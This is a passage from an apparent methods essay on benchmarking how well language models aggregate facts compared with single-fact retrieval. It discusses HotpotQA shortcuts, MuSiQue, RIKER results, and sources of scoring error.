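The tester therefore needs a baseline for guessing, which can be high for small counts. If six of the twenty mayors were born abroad, a random group of five contains exactly one of them 39% of the time, so a model that always answered "one" would get that score without knowing anything about any of the mayors. Totals with many possible values, such as the sum of the mayors' ages, are much harder to guess. A constant guess at the average is also worth scoring, since it did better than most models' estimates of population statistics.

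Exact and approximate answers need separate scores. Under the partial-credit rule in *OOLONG*, a model that is always off by one averages 0.75, the same as a model that is exactly right three times in four and far off otherwise. The aggregation gap should count only exact answers as correct, and the typical size of the errors can show how many failures were near misses.

The gap in this example has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if the questions are unrelated. With twenty components per question, the model would get every component right for only about 24 of the 200 questions, so the margin would grow to about 20 points. The tester could avoid this by testing the facts first and building the aggregate questions only from facts all the models know.

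### Removing one difficulty at a time

A model that knows all five facts can still fail to combine them for several reasons. The tester can narrow these down by repeating the same aggregate questions with more help each time.

| What the tester supplies | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| The names of the towns | Work out which mayors to check |
| The notices | Recall the facts |
| One line per town, such as "Tarnbridge: Graz" | Extract the facts from ordinary text |
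| A label on each line, such as "abroad" | Classify the birthplaces |
| A tool that runs code | Count |

*ListQA* includes such a condition by supplying the source page, and *OOLONG* does so by supplying the correct labels. The gain from one kind of help may depend on the others, so the tester should try each alone and in combination.

The number of facts also has to vary while the length of the text stays fixed. For example, the tester can keep the text at 10,000 tokens and replace some of the relevant notices with notices from towns the question doesn't ask about. Maekawa and colleagues varied the relevant share of a text in a similar way.

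Dividing a text into more documents can make a task harder even when the total length stays the same. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the text length and the position of the relevant information constant, and found that more documents posed a significant challenge for the models. The replacement notices should therefore match the originals in both number and total length. Their position and content also matter. Models use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, so *MUDDLE* (2026) keeps the source document in a fixed position while comparing kinds of distracting text.

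### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Early tests of multi-step questions show how easily a model can skip a step. Crowd workers wrote the questions in HotpotQA (2018) so that answering each one would require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard form, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine information from two. Its F1 score was 67, while the best systems of the time scored about 70. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The model is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the model can find the answer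 without using the paragraph about the reserve.

People could also skip steps. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, they scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs removed.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 required both steps. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out, as with the bonobo. Another 26 included more information than a reader needed, 8 had only one step, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* cites this study for the claim that nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-step questions need only one step. That figure seems to be the sum of 35 and 26, so it describes a sample of 100 bridge questions rather than the whole test.

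Harder irrelevant paragraphs helped less once the model had trained on them. Its score fell from 67 to 47 when the researchers chose paragraphs that were likely to fool it, but rose to 60 after it trained on such paragraphs.

The one-paragraph model did worse on questions that compare two facts. Asked which of two writers was born first, for example, it did little better than chance, because neither paragraph alone contained the answer. Counts and totals should also be hard to answer from one paragraph, for the same reason.

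A later check for shortcuts uses two versions of a question, each with only one of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. As *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) explains, a model that can still answer without the complete evidence is probably not connecting the facts. A similar check would work for counts. If the tester removes the notice about one foreign-born mayor and asks how many such mayors the remaining notices mention, the answer should fall from six to five. A model that still answers six has probably remembered or guessed the total.

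### Building questions from their components

Trivedi and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts in *MuSiQue* by joining single-fact questions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The set has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four steps.

Before joining two questions, the researchers checked that each step was necessary. They hid the name "Sam Nujoma" in the second question and gave a trained model the right paragraph along with nine others. If the model could still find Pohamba, they rejected the pair. They also rejected a pair if a model could answer its first question without any text. Of the second questions, 26.5% passed.

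This filter matters more as chains get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes all k steps with probability p^k, while a shortcut straight to the last step succeeds with probability r regardless of the chain's length. With p = 90% and four steps, the model completes the full chain 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time would do better. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want r to be below p^k.

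The filter detects only shortcuts that its own models can use, so stronger models may find more. When the researchers reran it with models trained on the finished questions, about a fifth of the second questions failed.

They also paired every question with an unanswerable version that has the same wording but lacks the text needed for one of the steps. A model gets credit only if it correctly identifies which version it can answer, so guessing from the wording doesn't work.

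MuSiQue includes the component questions for every chain, so testers can calculate a gap directly, though they don't always do so. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests a model on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, which have about 6,400 steps in total, counting repeats, but it scores the single steps on a sample of only 512. That is enough to compare two averages, but not to tell which wrong answers in the full set involved a missing component.

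### RIKER

RIKER, the test in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, applies the same bottom-up approach to counts, totals and lists. A program first fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, sales agents and rents, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear in all three, as they would in a real company's files.

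Each correct answer comes from the database, whether the question asks for the rent in one lease or the total rent from all of a landlord's leases. No language model writes the documents or grades the answers. About half of the questions require one document, and about 40% require several. The rest ask about people or details that don't appear in the documents, to see whether the model invents an answer.

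Because the program can produce new documents at any time, a model can't do well by memorizing an old set. On four separately generated sets of about 128,000 tokens each, the scores of two strong models varied by only 1.5 points, while a weak model's scores varied by 6.1 points.

The models had all the documents in their prompts. The table shows accuracy on single-document questions, then on aggregation questions, for six of the 11 models tested at all three lengths.

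| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% / 92.6% | 94.0% / 80.8% | 88.8% / 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2% / 95.5% | 92.3% / 75.5% | 83.5% / 55.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 84.5% / 86.6% | 87.6% / 70.6% | 81.4% / 55.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2% / 85.5% | 89.4% / 61.3% | 80.5% / 52.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6% / 87.5% | 83.4% / 51.9% | 75.5% / 46.9% |
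| GLM-4.6 | 93.6% / 86.6% | 91.4% / 69.1% | 47.3% / 19.6% |

In the two longer texts, every model did worse on aggregation than on single documents. In the shortest text, nine of the 33 models did better, although the paper says that aggregation lagged for all models.

These reversals are probably due to the small number of questions. The shortest text had only 110 questions, of which about 55 concerned single documents and 44 required aggregation. Each model answered them eight times, but repeating the same questions doesn't correct for an unusually hard selection. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) repeated the test with more questions. Qwen3-235B then scored 96% on single documents and 95% on aggregation at the shortest length, and only two of 35 models still did better on aggregation.

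RIKER's results don't show whether longer texts or more facts cause the decline. As the texts get longer, the number of documents rises from 110 to 369 and then 637, and the number of leases rises from 10 to 60, so calculating a total may require many more facts in the longest text.

RIKER also doesn't report an aggregation gap. Its single-document and aggregate questions use the same database, but the former aren't the components of the latter. In the middle-length test, about 150 single-document questions cover 369 documents, far too few to check every fact behind the totals. Some, such as finding an optional pet deposit in a particular lease, are also harder than the lookups that a count requires. The missing questions would be easy to generate, because the query that calculates a total could also list the entries it uses.

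Newer results make the remaining difficulty look smaller. Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, tested up to 91 models in partnership with Kamiwaza, the company that developed RIKER. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 did better on aggregation than on single documents at every length. It scored 98.3% on aggregation in the shortest text and 94.3% in the longest, compared with 97.1% and 92.1% on single documents.

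Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 98.4% on single documents in the shortest text but only 83.2% on aggregation. The gap was larger for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which scored 92.5% on single documents and 53.7% on aggregation. With reasoning, its scores rose to 94.6% and 97.3%. Because this comparison holds text length fixed, it is better evidence of a specific difficulty with aggregation than the decline in longer texts is. Reasoning also made both models much better at recognizing missing information, which may have contributed to their higher scores, since a model counting leases with a pet deposit has to notice which ones have none.

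Most models still did poorly on long texts. According to Lewis, as length increased, accuracy fell about twice as fast on aggregation as on single documents. Llama 4 Maverick's aggregation accuracy fell from 91.0% in the shortest text to 51.2% in the longest.

### Invented or real facts

Newly invented facts rule out memorization. They work well when the test supplies them in the prompt, as RIKER does, because the model only has to read them. But documents generated from templates are tidier than real ones, which may contain scanning errors, contradictions and inconsistent formats. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* treats success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for reliable work with real documents.

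Invented facts are more problematic in a test of memory, because someone has to train the model on them first. Fine-tuning on many versions of one sentence about Russ and his spouse is an odd way to learn about a person, since a real person usually appears in many contexts, along with related people and places. In the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, models that didn't write out the steps couldn't chain two invented facts, but one model sometimes chained an invented fact to a real one. A test with only invented facts would have missed this ability.

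Models learn real facts through ordinary training, but a correct answer about them may come from a shortcut. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. That filter is harder to apply to counts, because a number such as six appears in text about almost any subject. The tester would have to look for text that gives the number as the answer to that particular question.

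Real facts in random groups seem the best compromise for a closed-book test of aggregation. The model has learned each fact naturally, but nobody has published the total for the group. General knowledge can still help. Most English mayors were born in England, for example, so a low guess at how many in a group were born elsewhere will often be right. The tester could also run the same design with invented facts. If the gap is similar in both versions, neither memorization nor unnatural training is likely to explain it.

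### Errors that look like aggregation failures

Random groups don't suit every test, because people often want totals for natural groups, such as all the mayors in a country. A government website may already publish those totals. If the test supplies documents, the tester can ask the same questions without them. A model that still gives the right totals may know them from training. Changing one fact in the documents is a stronger check, because the correct total then differs from any published one.

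**Errors in the answer key.** If 2% of the facts in the key are wrong, at least one wrong fact will appear in about 10% of five-fact questions, 33% of twenty-fact questions and 87% of hundred-fact questions. To limit this compounding, Trivedi and colleagues removed every single-fact question that none of five trained models could even partly answer.

If people work out the totals separately from the component answers, their mistakes can look like the model's aggregation failures. Calculating the totals from the same answer key used for the component questions largely prevents this. If that key has a wrong birthplace, which may make the total wrong, a model that knows the right one fails the component question, and the tester then leaves out the aggregate question when measuring the gap.

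**Answers can go out of date.** Suppose each town has a 10% chance of replacing its mayor within a year. The chance that at least one of the twenty mayors will change is then 88%, and the correct count may change too. Every question should therefore specify a date, and all the facts should be true on that date. Models whose training ended at different times may still know different mayors, so the component questions have to specify the same date as the aggregate question.

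**Model judges.** Many tests use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. If the judge misjudges 3% of component answers, it will get at least one component wrong in 14% of five-component questions, and the tester may put those questions in the wrong row of the table. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* cites research that documents 12 biases in such judges, and a company's blog post that found a correlation of only 0.55 between one popular set of automatic scores and human ratings.

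A simple program can replace the judge for grading numbers if it accepts both "6" and "six". Lists are harder to grade because the same item can have several names. The tester can reduce this problem by asking for items in a fixed form or having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

**Refusals and unfinished answers.** In the worked example, suppose 20 of the 48 aggregation failures were refusals. The gap is still 41% if the refusals count as errors, but the model was wrong on 28 of the 98 questions it attempted, or 29%. The tester should report both figures, as with GPT-5.2's refusals on *OOLONG*.

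Test sets should also count unfinished answers separately. In RIKER's longest text, Qwen3-4B hit its output limit on 37% of the aggregation questions, which usually means a model is repeating itself endlessly. It got 17.8% of all the aggregation questions right, or about 28% of those it finished.
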